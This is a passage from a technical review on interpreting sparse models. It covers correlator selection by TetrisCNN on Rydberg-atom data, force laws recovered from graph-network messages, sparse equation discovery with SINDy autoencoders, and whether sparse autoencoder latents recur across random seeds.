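Cybiński and colleagues tested whether the selection depends on the penalty by varying $\lambda_{\max}$ and training ten networks from different random starting weights at each value. Once $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeded about 0.1, the average activations showed that the same hidden units stayed active as in the main experiments, one for Ising and three for XY. Accuracy hardly changed over the whole range. The penalties are mild at this threshold, as the table shows, so the value of 1,000 used for the main results is far stronger than necessary.

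Averaging over seeds can hide disagreements between runs. If five networks used only branch A and five used only branch B, each branch would have an average activation of 0.5 on a scale where 1 is full use. The averages would be the same if all ten networks used each branch at 0.5.

Averages near zero leave much less room for variation between runs. Since the size of an activation can't be negative, a branch that averages 0.01 over ten runs can't exceed 0.1 in any of them. The sweep is therefore good evidence that strong penalties remove the same branches each time. It is less informative about weak penalties, where several branches have sizeable averages and different runs could be using different branches.

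Another test does give results for individual networks. Each input to the XY classifier combines an X snapshot with a Z snapshot taken at the same stage of a different run, so the pairing is arbitrary. Cybiński and colleagues shuffled the pairs ten times and retrained the network from scratch each time. All ten networks kept the same three branches and had a quadratic boundary of the same form. The coefficients varied more. With the coefficient of $C_{\text{adj}}$ scaled to 1, the diagonal correlator's coefficient was −0.76 (standard deviation 0.06) and the squared X magnetisation's was 0.59 (standard deviation 0.09).

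This is the paper's strongest evidence for reproducibility, but all ten networks used snapshots from the same experiment, with the same labels, penalties and candidate patterns. Shuffling the pairs would not remove any systematic measurement error.

### What the selected correlators track

The Ising descriptor doesn't detect the transition the experiment was designed to study. The order parameter for that transition is the staggered magnetisation, which compares sites on the black squares of a checkerboard with sites on the white squares. Scholl and colleagues report that the array is still in its disordered phase for the first 1.5 microseconds, so the label boundary at 1.1 microseconds comes too early. In ground-state calculations, the staggered magnetisation rises most steeply at about 3.2 microseconds for a 6 × 6 array and 2.6 microseconds for a 10 × 10 array.

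At 1.1 microseconds, the atoms are leaving their uniform starting state. The magnetisation is a sensible way to follow this smooth crossover. It would be of little use for the later transition, because it is zero for both a perfect checkerboard and a random arrangement with equal numbers of each spin.

The sparsity penalty didn't cause this mismatch, because the labels determined what the classifier had to distinguish. All five methods for setting the labels found the crossover and missed the later transition, and Cybiński and colleagues leave the reason open. The snapshots do contain signs of the transition. In *Wave function network description and Kolmogorov complexity of quantum many-body systems* (2023), Mendes-Santos, Schmitt and colleagues analysed the same experiment by linking snapshots that differ in only a few spins. From the distances between snapshots, they estimated how many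 variables are needed to describe the data. This number rose until about 2 microseconds and then fell steadily as the array passed through the transition, which they place near 2.6 microseconds.

The XY classifier has a different problem. A linear formula with only the two Z correlators reproduces 96.53% of its decisions, although physicists don't normally treat either correlator as an order parameter. Adding the squared X magnetisation helps mainly near the transition, where it reduces the formula's disagreement with the classifier from about 3% to zero. Networks trained on equal numbers of snapshots show the same imbalance towards Z, with accuracies of 91.19% for the Z basis alone, 70.28% for the X basis alone and 93.07% for a half-and-half mixture.

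The Z correlators mostly measure how much of the starting checkerboard is left. Chen and colleagues explain that this can't identify an XY ferromagnet, calling the loss of Z magnetisation by itself "insufficient to diagnose the phase". When they removed the field gradually, the checkerboard faded and X correlations grew. When they switched it off suddenly, the checkerboard also vanished, but the X correlations stayed near zero because the energy added by the sudden switch had destroyed the order.

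The classifier would group disordered snapshots from the sudden version with the ferromagnet, because the left side of the fitted boundary formula is 0.35 when every correlator is zero. Its training data came only from the gradual version, in which the checkerboard disappears as XY order grows. Like the two thermometers in the first section, these two changes are interchangeable unless someone intervenes to separate them.

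A term proportional to the magnetisation $C_X$ appeared consistently across the ten shuffles, with an average coefficient of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.06. This is odd because, by the symmetry of the XY model, magnetisations of 0.5 and −0.5 are equally good signs of order, so the boundary should contain only $C_X^2$. With the average coefficients, a magnetisation of 0.5 adds about 0.29 to the left side, while −0.5 adds only 0.01.

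The network trained only on X snapshots is even more lopsided. Its boundary is $C_X^2 + 0.85\,C_X - 0.36 = 0$, which has solutions at 0.31 and −1.16. Magnetisation can't be below −1, so this network classifies a state as ordered only when the magnetisation is positive. Cybiński and colleagues note that measurement errors in the experiment give the X magnetisation a small non-zero average, and warn that a classifier could exploit such an error. The lopsided boundaries could be a sign that their networks do this, in which case that part of the formula is an artefact even though it is reproducible.

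### Changing the task or the candidates

The branches the network uses depend on what it is trained to predict. Cybiński and colleagues trained versions of TetrisCNN to predict the laser settings from the same Ising snapshots, with the same penalties. When predicting the detuning (how far the laser is from the atoms' resonance), the network again relied mainly on the single-site branch. When predicting the drive strength (how strongly the laser couples an atom's two states), the single-site branch dropped out and several pair branches survived.

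The number of branches that survive also depends on what counts as one descriptor. When rotated patterns didn't have to share a branch, the XY network kept five branches instead of three, because horizontal and vertical pairs now had separate branches, as did the two diagonals. Its accuracy was about one percentage point higher, with most of the gain near the transition. One possible reason is that a 6 × 7 array doesn't look the same after a quarter turn.

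Larger patterns made little difference. When the candidates included 4 × 4 patterns and patterns covering the whole array, the penalty removed both. For the XY data, removing the 4 × 4 branch reduced accuracy by about one point, so that branch probably contained some useful information about more distant spins.

TetrisCNN cannot learn some descriptors, whatever the penalty. It averages over the lattice, which discards all information about position, so no branch can compare the corners with the middle. In *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning*, de Schoulepnikoff, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) found a case where position matters. They trained a variational autoencoder, with a KL penalty, on unlabelled snapshots from another array of Rydberg atoms. Two latents stayed active, and one revealed a range of experimental settings in which order appears only at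 the corners. A descriptor built from the products of opposite corner spins separated this regime from the one with order along the edges. TetrisCNN could have described those snapshots only with lattice-wide averages, in which the four corners count for very little.

The formulas can also fail outside the data they were fitted to. Cybiński and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search over algebraic expressions, to approximate the network's full output in terms of its surviving branches. They compared the formulas with the network on artificial snapshots, made by flipping four random spins in a disordered, ferromagnetic or antiferromagnetic configuration. For the network that predicts drive strength, the formulas explained 82–92% of the variance in its output on real snapshots. On the disordered artificial ones, every formula did worse than a constant guess. One formula also ranked the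 ferromagnetic snapshots in nearly the reverse of the network's order.

The boundary fitted to the Ising classifier passed the same test with 100% agreement, but the test was easy. Flipping four of 64 spins changes the magnetisation by at most 0.125. The absolute magnetisation therefore stays at or above 0.875 for ferromagnetic snapshots and at or below 0.125 for antiferromagnetic ones, both far from the threshold of 0.387. The more complicated XY boundary was not tested this way.

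### How much of the choice comes from the penalty

The flat accuracy curves support Cybiński and colleagues' view that the penalty selects one simple solution from a large family of equivalent ones. This view fits the Ising classifier better than the XY one, where dropping the 4 × 4 pattern or imposing rotational symmetry lowered accuracy by about a percentage point. Equally accurate classifiers can also make different decisions, since two XY classifiers that are each wrong on 6.5% of snapshots could disagree on as many as 13%.

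The architecture creates part of this family. Apart from edge effects, all five branches can compute the magnetisation, so a task that needs only the magnetisation has at least five solutions regardless of the data. These solutions use different branches but the same descriptor. Equally accurate networks that relied on different correlators would be a bigger problem for a physical interpretation. The regression on correlators can distinguish these two situations, but a plot of branch activations can't.

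The best evidence about what happens without graded penalties comes from the simulations in Cybiński and colleagues' 2024 paper. They trained networks to predict a physical parameter, such as field strength or temperature, from snapshots of a 150-spin chain and of the Ising gauge theory. They ran five initialisations at each penalty setting.

| Simulated data | Equal penalties | Larger penalties for later patterns in the list |
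|---|---|---|
| Ising chain, Z basis | Mostly three adjacent spins, with some use of pairs | Adjacent pairs, then single spins as the differences grow |
| Ising chain, Y basis | Several three-spin patterns with different spacings | Adjacent pairs, but unstable at very large penalties |
| Ising gauge theory | 2 × 2 pattern, with some larger ones | 2 × 2 pattern |

For the chain in the Z basis, the data alone don't favour the magnetisation. The network learned three-spin, two-spin or one-spin patterns from the same snapshots, depending on how steeply the penalties rose. Once the penalties differed enough, all five runs selected the same pattern, so agreement between seeds mainly reflected the penalty ranking they shared. Accuracy fell only slightly when the network switched to single spins. In the Y basis, very large penalties sharply reduced accuracy and made the selection vary between runs,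 probably because they suppressed the correlator needed for the task.

In the gauge theory, by contrast, the 2 × 2 pattern was usually dominant at every setting, including equal penalties. Runs differed in the extra patterns that appeared under weak penalties. In the raw data, only one of the correlators that fit in the 2 × 2 window, a product of four spins, changed continuously with temperature. The others settled to constant values as the number of snapshots grew. No smaller pattern could replace the four-spin product, so a preference for small patterns had little effect on which pattern dominated.

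The 2026 results on real atoms are closer to those for the chain. With these five patterns, these labels and a preference for fewer spins, the survivors are stable over a wide range of penalty strengths. Below the threshold of about 0.1, the stability is no longer evident, and the averages over ten seeds don't show whether each network uses several branches or different networks use different ones. Plotting the ten runs separately, with the correlators that each branch computes, would show which is the case.

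## Force laws and equations read from sparse hidden layers

Before training, TetrisCNN's designers fixed what each branch could compute. Most hidden units have no assigned meaning, so researchers have to interpret them after training. Simulated physics is a good test of these interpretations because researchers can check them against the simulator's equations.

### Particles that exchange messages

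Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, simulated groups of four or eight interacting particles and trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration. A graph network has two main parts here. The message function $\phi^e$ takes the properties of two particles, such as their positions, masses and charges, and outputs a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up all the messages to a particle, component by component. The node function $\phi^v$ then computes the acceleration from this sum and the particle's own properties:

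$$\text{acceleration}_i = \phi^v\Big(v_i,\ \sum_{j \ne i} \phi^e(v_i, v_j)\Big)$$

Newton's mechanics has the same structure. Each neighbour exerts a force, and the sum of these forces divided by the mass gives the acceleration. But the training data contain only accelerations, so training doesn't require the network's messages to be forces.

Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network. Three had 100 message components, with either no constraint, an L1 penalty of strength 0.01 on the messages, or a KL penalty. The fourth was a bottleneck with as many components as the space has dimensions, two or three. They then fitted each of the two or three most active components in each network as a weighted sum of the true force components. The table gives the share of variance that these fits explained.

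| Force law | No constraint | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| $1/r$, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| $1/r$, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| $1/r^2$, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| $1/r^2$, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
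| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

These differences would not have been apparent from prediction error. For springs in 2D, the error was 0.047 without a constraint and 0.045 with L1, although only the L1 network's messages matched the forces. The KL network's error was much higher, at 1.7.

Charges are the exception for L1. In 3D, the L1 network predicted accelerations slightly better than the bottleneck (an error of 0.94 against 0.99), but its messages had almost no linear relation to the force. Cranmer and colleagues don't explain this. The message may have been the electric field, with the node function multiplying it by the receiving particle's charge later. Because the charges are randomly +1 or −1, the field points along the force half the time and against it the other half, so a linear fit would score about zero even though the physics was right. However, a search for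 a formula also failed on these messages, even though it could use both charges, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

### Why the messages mix the force components

Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass for simplicity. If a particle has one neighbour, which exerts force $f_1$ and sends message $e_1$, then $\phi^v(e_1) = f_1$. If it has two, then $\phi^v(e_1 + e_2) = f_1 + f_2$. Together these give

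$$\phi^v(e_1 + e_2) = \phi^v(e_1) + \phi^v(e_2)$$

The node function must therefore be linear in the messages, so $f = Ae$ for some matrix $A$. If messages and forces have the same number of dimensions and $A$ is invertible, then $e = A^{-1}f$, and each message component is a weighted sum of force components. Any invertible $A$ works. When messages have 100 components, $A$ has no inverse, and the messages can also contain information that doesn't affect the node function's output.

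One network could send a two-dimensional force of $(3, 4)$ as the message $(3, 4)$. Another could rotate its axes by 45 degrees and send $(4.95, 0.71)$, which its node function rotates back. As in the earlier example with two sources, L1 favours axes along which many data points lie. If forces point in every direction equally often, there are no such axes. The average L1 norm is then $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, times the size of the force for any perpendicular pair of axes, so L1 does not select the physicist's $x$ and $y$.

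It is less obvious why L1 should leave exactly two components. If three message directions of length one are 60 degrees apart, and each force is expressed through the two nearest ones, the average L1 norm is about 1.10 times the size of the force. This is lower than with two perpendicular directions, so the penalty alone could favour a third component. Each component would then be only roughly linear in the force, with a score of about 0.85. The L1 networks scored 1.000 on springs and the $1/r$ force, so training did not produce this solution there.

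The derivation also assumes perfect predictions for any number of particles, whereas training uses a fixed number. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, point out that a network with wide messages could send each neighbour's properties instead of a force, leaving the node function to compute the forces. They trained networks on four or six particles and tested them on more. The error rose sharply for networks with more than three message components, while those with two or three generalised better. Testing with more particles can therefore distinguish networks that perform equally well on the original task.

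### From messages to formulas

To find a force law, Cranmer and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the component that varied most. For 2D springs with the L1 penalty, the result, slightly rounded, was

$$e_1 \approx (0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right) - 0.0025$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the displacements between two particles and $r$ is their distance. The simulated force is $2(\Delta x, \Delta y)(1 - 1/r)$. The message is thus $0.30F_x + 0.68F_y$ plus a tiny constant, which measures the force along an axis tilted about 66 degrees from $x$. The dependence on distance is correct, and it would be the same along any other axis.

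The physical quantity that a message represents is also partly arbitrary. One formula from the bottleneck for the $1/r^2$ force includes the sending particle's mass but not the receiving particle's, so the message represents an acceleration. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) explain in *SymTorch* that this is equivalent to the message representing a force, since either the message function or the update function can divide by the receiving particle's mass.

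They also repeated the experiment in 2D with four force laws, checking two components per network. L1 gave the correct form for six of the eight messages, compared with four for KL and four with no constraint. The bottleneck got all eight, as did a new version that gradually removed the least variable components during training. Miles Cranmer is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent replication. The standard for success was fairly loose. One L1 formula counted as correct adds a spurious 0.435 to the displacement, and several others contain only $\Delta x$ or only $\Delta y$.

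The KL network for springs gave the correct form of the force law in both messages, one along $x$ and the other along $y$, but its prediction error was 7.29, compared with 0.20 for the L1 network. A hidden layer can therefore contain a recognisable law even when the network predicts badly.

Since the bottleneck recovered the forces at least as reliably as the L1 penalty, much of the success is due to the architecture, which computes pairwise messages and adds them. The penalty's advantage is that researchers don't need to know the number of dimensions in advance. Without the network, symbolic regression on raw data from six particles found nothing meaningful. Tan and colleagues also cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which transformers predicted planetary motion accurately but implied different force laws for different samples.

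### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known formula. They used a simulation of 215,854 dark matter halos, which are clumps of dark matter held together by gravity. They trained the network to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using the properties of that halo and its neighbours. With an L1 penalty, one of the 100 message components had a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the other 99 had standard deviations below 0.00000001.

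Symbolic regression turned this network into a formula with an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the new formula has seven fitted constants and the old one has three. The hand-designed formula adds up the mass within a fixed distance, and the new one also has a nearly fixed cut-off. It weights each neighbour by distance with an exponent of about 20, so beyond a certain point, doubling the distance cuts a neighbour's contribution by a factor of more than a million.

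A second test excluded the densest 20% of halos from training. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the excluded halos, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The search also produced the same form of equation without those halos. This is good evidence that the formula is stable and useful, but without a known law nobody can check whether its terms correspond to the real causes. A single component at least has no axes to rotate, so only its sign, scale and offset are undetermined.

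### Sparse equations in learned coordinates

*Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (Champion, Lusch and colleagues, 2019) applies the L1 penalty to the coefficients of an equation instead of to activations. Its SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) autoencoder compresses measurements into a few latents and models each latent's rate of change as a weighted sum of candidate terms, such as $z_1$, $z_1 z_2$ or $\sin z_1$. The penalty shrinks the weights, and every 500 passes through the data, training permanently removes any term whose weight is below 0.1 in magnitude. A final phase without the penalty undoes the shrinkage. All the latents can stay active, because the method reduces the number of terms in the equations, not the number of active latents.

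One test used the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables. Champion and colleagues hid these variables in 128 measurements, each a mixture of the variables and their cubes. The autoencoder found equations that look wrong at first:

| Textbook equations | Equations from the autoencoder |
|---|---|
| $\dot z_1 = -10z_1 + 10z_2$ | $\dot z_1 = -10.0z_1 - 10.9z_2$ |
| $\dot z_2 = 28z_1 - z_2 - z_1z_3$ | $\dot z_2 = -0.9z_2 + 9.6z_1z_3$ |
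| $\dot z_3 = -2.67z_3 + z_1z_2$ | $\dot z_3 = -7.1 - 2.7z_3 - 3.1z_1z_2$ |

The second equation has no separate $z_1$ term, and the third has an extra constant. Both differences disappear if we write $z_3 = 0.524\,\tilde z_3 - 2.665$. The shift turns part of the product $z_1z_3$ into a multiple of $z_1$, and it cancels the constant, since $-7.1 + 2.7 \times 2.665$ is about zero. Replacing $z_2$ with $-0.917\,\tilde z_2$ then gives

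$$\dot{z}_1 = -10.0z_1 + 10.0\tilde z_2, \quad \dot{\tilde z}_2 = 27.7z_1 - 0.9\tilde z_2 - 5.5z_1\tilde z_3, \quad \dot{\tilde z}_3 = -2.7\tilde z_3 + 5.5z_1\tilde z_2$$

Multiplying all three variables by 5.5 reduces the two coefficients of 5.5 to 1 and gives almost exactly the textbook system. Both versions have seven terms, so counting terms can't determine which coordinates are right. Champion and colleagues knew which substitution to make because they already knew the textbook system.

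Rescaling also affects the penalty. If every latent becomes ten times larger, the coefficient of a product such as $z_1z_3$ becomes ten times smaller. A coefficient of 0.5 falls to 0.05, below the removal threshold, although the dynamics are the same. This resembles the rescaling loophole for activations.

Champion and colleagues trained ten autoencoders on each system, changing only the starting weights.

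| System | Equations found in ten runs | Does prediction error identify the right form? |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 7 terms in two runs, 10 in two, 11 in one, 15 or more in five | No, the 10-term models had the lowest errors |
| Reaction-diffusion | Linear oscillation in three, nonlinear in six, three terms in one | No, the two kinds of oscillation had similar errors |
| Pendulum | Correct equation in five | Yes, the five correct models did best |

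The featured Lorenz model was the more accurate of the two models with the fewest terms. The sparsity penalty alone didn't reliably produce it, so the equation also depended on preferring simpler models when choosing between runs. The reaction-diffusion data came from a single starting condition, which may have provided too little variety to separate the two oscillations.

*When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) argues that this problem is common in systems that aren't chaotic, where different equations can generate identical behaviour. Chaotic trajectories cover enough of the possible states to rule out the alternatives, so tests on chaotic systems can make discovery methods look more reliable than they are. But chaos doesn't determine the coordinates. Tan and colleagues recovered the Lorenz system's shape only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, and *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder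 for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) also needed a change of coordinates to match the original equations.

### Two formulas for brain tissue

Disagreement can also arise without learned coordinates. In *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization and automated model discovery*, McCulloch, St. Pierre and colleagues (2023) used fixed candidate terms to model how human brain tissue resists stretching, compression and shear. Their network has eight terms built from $I_1$ and $I_2$, two standard measures of deformation. They penalised the sum of $|w|^p$ over the weights $w$, where $p = 1$ gives L1, and trained each setting 100 times from different starting weights.

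With $p$ at 0.5 or 1 and the strongest penalty, nearly all the runs ended with one term, but some kept $I_2 - 3$ and others kept $\exp(w(I_2 - 3))$. McCulloch and colleagues attribute this difference to the nonlinear fitting problem, which has several local minima.

The two formulas from these runs are almost the same function on these data. In the experiments, $I_2 - 3$ never exceeds about 0.04, and over such a short range an exponential is nearly a straight line. When the coefficients are fitted without shrinkage, the predicted stresses differ by at most about 2%, and the losses are 0.071 and 0.069. But the formulas would differ by a factor of about three if they were extrapolated beyond the tested range to tissue stretched to twice its length.

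Neither formula is the best one-term formula. McCulloch and colleagues fitted each term separately and found that $(I_2 - 3)^2$ has a loss of 0.059. L1 disfavors this term because its coefficient is about 19.6, compared with 0.84 for the linear term. At a penalty strength of 0.1, those coefficients would add 1.96 and 0.08 to the loss. The quadratic term needs a large coefficient only because squaring makes small deformations much smaller, so the penalty partly depends on the units.

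A second network used eight candidate terms, which were powers of the stretches with fixed exponents. Fixing the exponents makes the fitting problem convex, with a single minimum, and the runs consistently selected similar terms. The strongest preference was for an exponent of −8, the lowest on the list. The runs agreed because they all had the same limited set of options, and McCulloch and colleagues suspect that the best value lies outside that set, since earlier studies had found exponents of −18 and −19.

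### What repeats between runs

*SJEPA* (2026), which learns latents whose motion follows a sparse equation, shows the same mixture of stable and arbitrary parts. In its first experiment, all three seeds selected the same oscillator terms, but one had reversed signs. This difference is harmless because flipping the sign of one latent turns $\dot z_1 = z_2,\ \dot z_2 = -z_1$ into $\dot z_1 = -z_2,\ \dot z_2 = z_1$. A second experiment, on a pendulum, added a neural network to correct an incomplete equation. Without a penalty on the correction, one of the equation's coefficients fell from 0.96 to 0.33 because the network modeled much of what that term had described. The penalty therefore affected how much of the motion the readable equation explained.

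In other cases, results differ between seeds because some runs find the wrong equation. *UNIDE* (2026) presents a method for finding equations from noisy data and retrains it with five encoder seeds. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the share of exact matches ranged across seeds from 59% to 93% with 10% noise, and from 0% to 88% with 80% noise. The runs shared a denoiser and a starting point, so fully independent runs might vary more. In *Uncertainty quantification in model discovery by distilling interpretable material constitutive models* (2025), by contrast, five starting points per test case led to models that differed mainly in a few terms and performed about equally well.

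| Case | What usually repeats | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between particles | The space of forces and the dependence on distance | Axes, scale, and whether messages are forces or accelerations |
| Successful Lorenz models | The dynamics | Sign, scale and offset of each latent, and so the visible terms |
| One-term brain models | The use of $I_2$ and the curve over the tested range | The formula, and so predictions for larger deformations |

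Whether two runs agree therefore depends on how we compare them. Suppose two networks encode the same 2D force with axes 45 degrees apart. If forces point equally in all directions, the first components of the networks' messages have a correlation of only 0.71, although a linear regression can reconstruct either network's messages perfectly from the other's. The regression is the right test of whether both networks represent the force, but a claim that a particular unit represents a particular quantity requires the individual units to match.

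## Whether sparse autoencoders agree across random seeds

Researchers usually interpret a sparse autoencoder one latent at a time, so they need individual latents to recur from run to run. The standard test is to train several autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and compare their dictionaries. Reported overlap ranges from 30% to more than 90% of latents, depending on the autoencoder and on what counts as a match.

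### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so researchers look for each latent's counterpart by comparing decoder directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other run, even if several latents share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner and maximises total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment efficiently.

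Suppose one run has two latents, at 0° and 30° in a plane, and another has two at 15° and 105°. Both latents in the first run are closest to the 15° latent, so nearest-neighbour matching gives an average cosine of 0.97. One-to-one matching has to pair one of them with the 105° latent, so its best possible average is 0.61. The nearest-neighbour average therefore does not show that the first run has no counterpart for the 105° latent.

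In practice, the two methods give similar results. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matching latents with either. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the latents matched by the two methods were about 98% the same.

Both studies count two latents as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This standard is fairly loose, since the two directions can be up to about 46 degrees apart. Raising the threshold lowers every autoencoder's share of recurring latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the designs ranked in the same order at each threshold they tried.

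Song and colleagues avoid a threshold by averaging over all the pairs. For two dictionaries of $m$ directions, $d_j$ and $d'_j$, each of length one, their score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|d_j \cdot d'_{\pi(j)}\right|$$

where $\pi$ assigns each latent in the first dictionary a different partner in the second. They call this the pairwise mean correlation coefficient, although it compares directions and not activations. "Mean matched cosine" is a plainer name.

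Pairs of dictionaries with the same average cosine similarity can differ in the share of latents they have in common. If half the latent pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and half have 0.43, the average is 0.69 and 50% of the latents count as shared. The average is also 0.69 if every pair has a cosine of 0.69, but then none of the latents count as shared.

Similar decoder directions also don't guarantee that two latents fire on the same inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent can have the right decoder direction but almost never be among the $k$ largest activations. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both the mean matched cosine and the correlation between matched latents' activations. One of its autoencoders for Pythia-160M, which selects latents one at a time, had a mean matched cosine of 0.86 but an activation correlation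 of only 0.41. Nearly 40% of that autoencoder's latents were near-copies of others. These copies probably explain part of the gap, because their directions match easily but each run can divide the activations among them differently.

### How much agreement chance produces

Even random dictionaries have some similarity when each latent is matched to its closest partner, because there are thousands of candidates. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it. This is far below the 0.7 cutoff for a shared latent, so chance has almost no effect on the count of shared latents at this size, but it does raise the average similarity.

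The chance level is higher in fewer dimensions. For example, if a model's activations mostly vary within 100 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions in those dimensions to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.4 with it. A baseline that draws directions from all 768 dimensions would then make the agreement look more impressive than it is.

Two ICML 2026 papers tracked agreement between runs during training and compared it with random baselines. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training makes the directions more similar across runs, but similarity in what the latents do takes longer to develop.

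Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* studied a small transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the average nearest-neighbour cosine of the TopK autoencoders kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73. This is 2.44 times the random level, so the random level must be about 0.30.

Multiples of the random level aren't comparable between models of different sizes, because the random level differs. In this 128-dimensional transformer, even perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times the random level. Liu reports 4.3 to 4.7 times for Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions and a lower random level.

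Liu also found that resetting dead latents produced a misleading peak in similarity. Similarity rose to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level for training without resets. The peak may have occurred because both runs had just reset their dead latents to match similar data.

### Latents that appear in only one run

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using different random seeds but the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched latents between runs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their latents by this test, compared with 30% for an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. They first reported these numbers in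 January 2025 and repeated them in the version published in 2026.

The cosine similarities in the Pythia comparison formed two clusters, one of closely matched pairs of latents and one of largely unrelated pairs. The low match rate is therefore not just due to a threshold that narrowly excludes many good matches.

Even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other runs, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would remain unmatched. Some latents must therefore be much less likely to recur than others.

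Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent and use that explanation to predict which passages would activate it. Guessing would be right half the time, and the average score was 0.72. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but some found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a clear explanation doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

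"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" attributes the disagreement between seeds to the loss function's many local minima. It concludes that an autoencoder's features are one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

They also learned that Google had used the same seed for every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection for the Gemma 2 models. If two of these autoencoders have similar features, their shared starting weights could be part of the reason.

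### Stable and unstable features

To estimate how often each latent recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. All of them saw the same training data in the same order. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Comparisons between stable and unstable latents leave out the other 38%, which must have recurred in roughly 60% of runs on average.

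With the same number of latents, the share of unstable features ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B to 22% in an early layer of GPT-2. Gemma is much larger, so larger models don't necessarily have less stable features.

These figures look much better than those of Paulo and Belrose, even for the same model. On Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 8–11% were unstable, while Paulo and Belrose found that 35% were unique to one of nine runs. The definitions explain some of the gap, since a latent that recurs in 10% of runs doesn't count as unstable but has a 43% chance of appearing in none of the other eight runs. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, and they used the output of a feedforward layer instead of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

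More training reduces instability only up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly.

To test how much the unstable latents matter, the researchers set some latents to zero. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Even so, removing the unstable latents reduced explained variance only slightly, and much less than removing the stable ones did. They saw the same difference when they put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

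Stable and unstable latents also seem to represent different kinds of features. Among latents whose explanations scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tro", while a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar expressions. In a test of 100 latents, GPT-5 correctly identified whether a latent was stable 88% of the time from the explanations alone.

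The unstable latents still seem to help with reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues started an autoencoder from recurring features and trained it a little further, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions.

### Different latents in the same subspace

Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds may learn different individual latents that still cover the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this using effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the unstable latents spread over about 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents.

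The main dimensions of the unstable set in one run also described the unstable sets in other runs well. This is better evidence that runs share a few leading dimensions than that they share the whole subspace, because even a random 450-dimensional subspace captures about 59% of the squared length of any direction. A simple classifier trained to tell unstable directions from the rest in one run did almost as well on other runs, with an F1 score of about 0.73 (1 is perfect).

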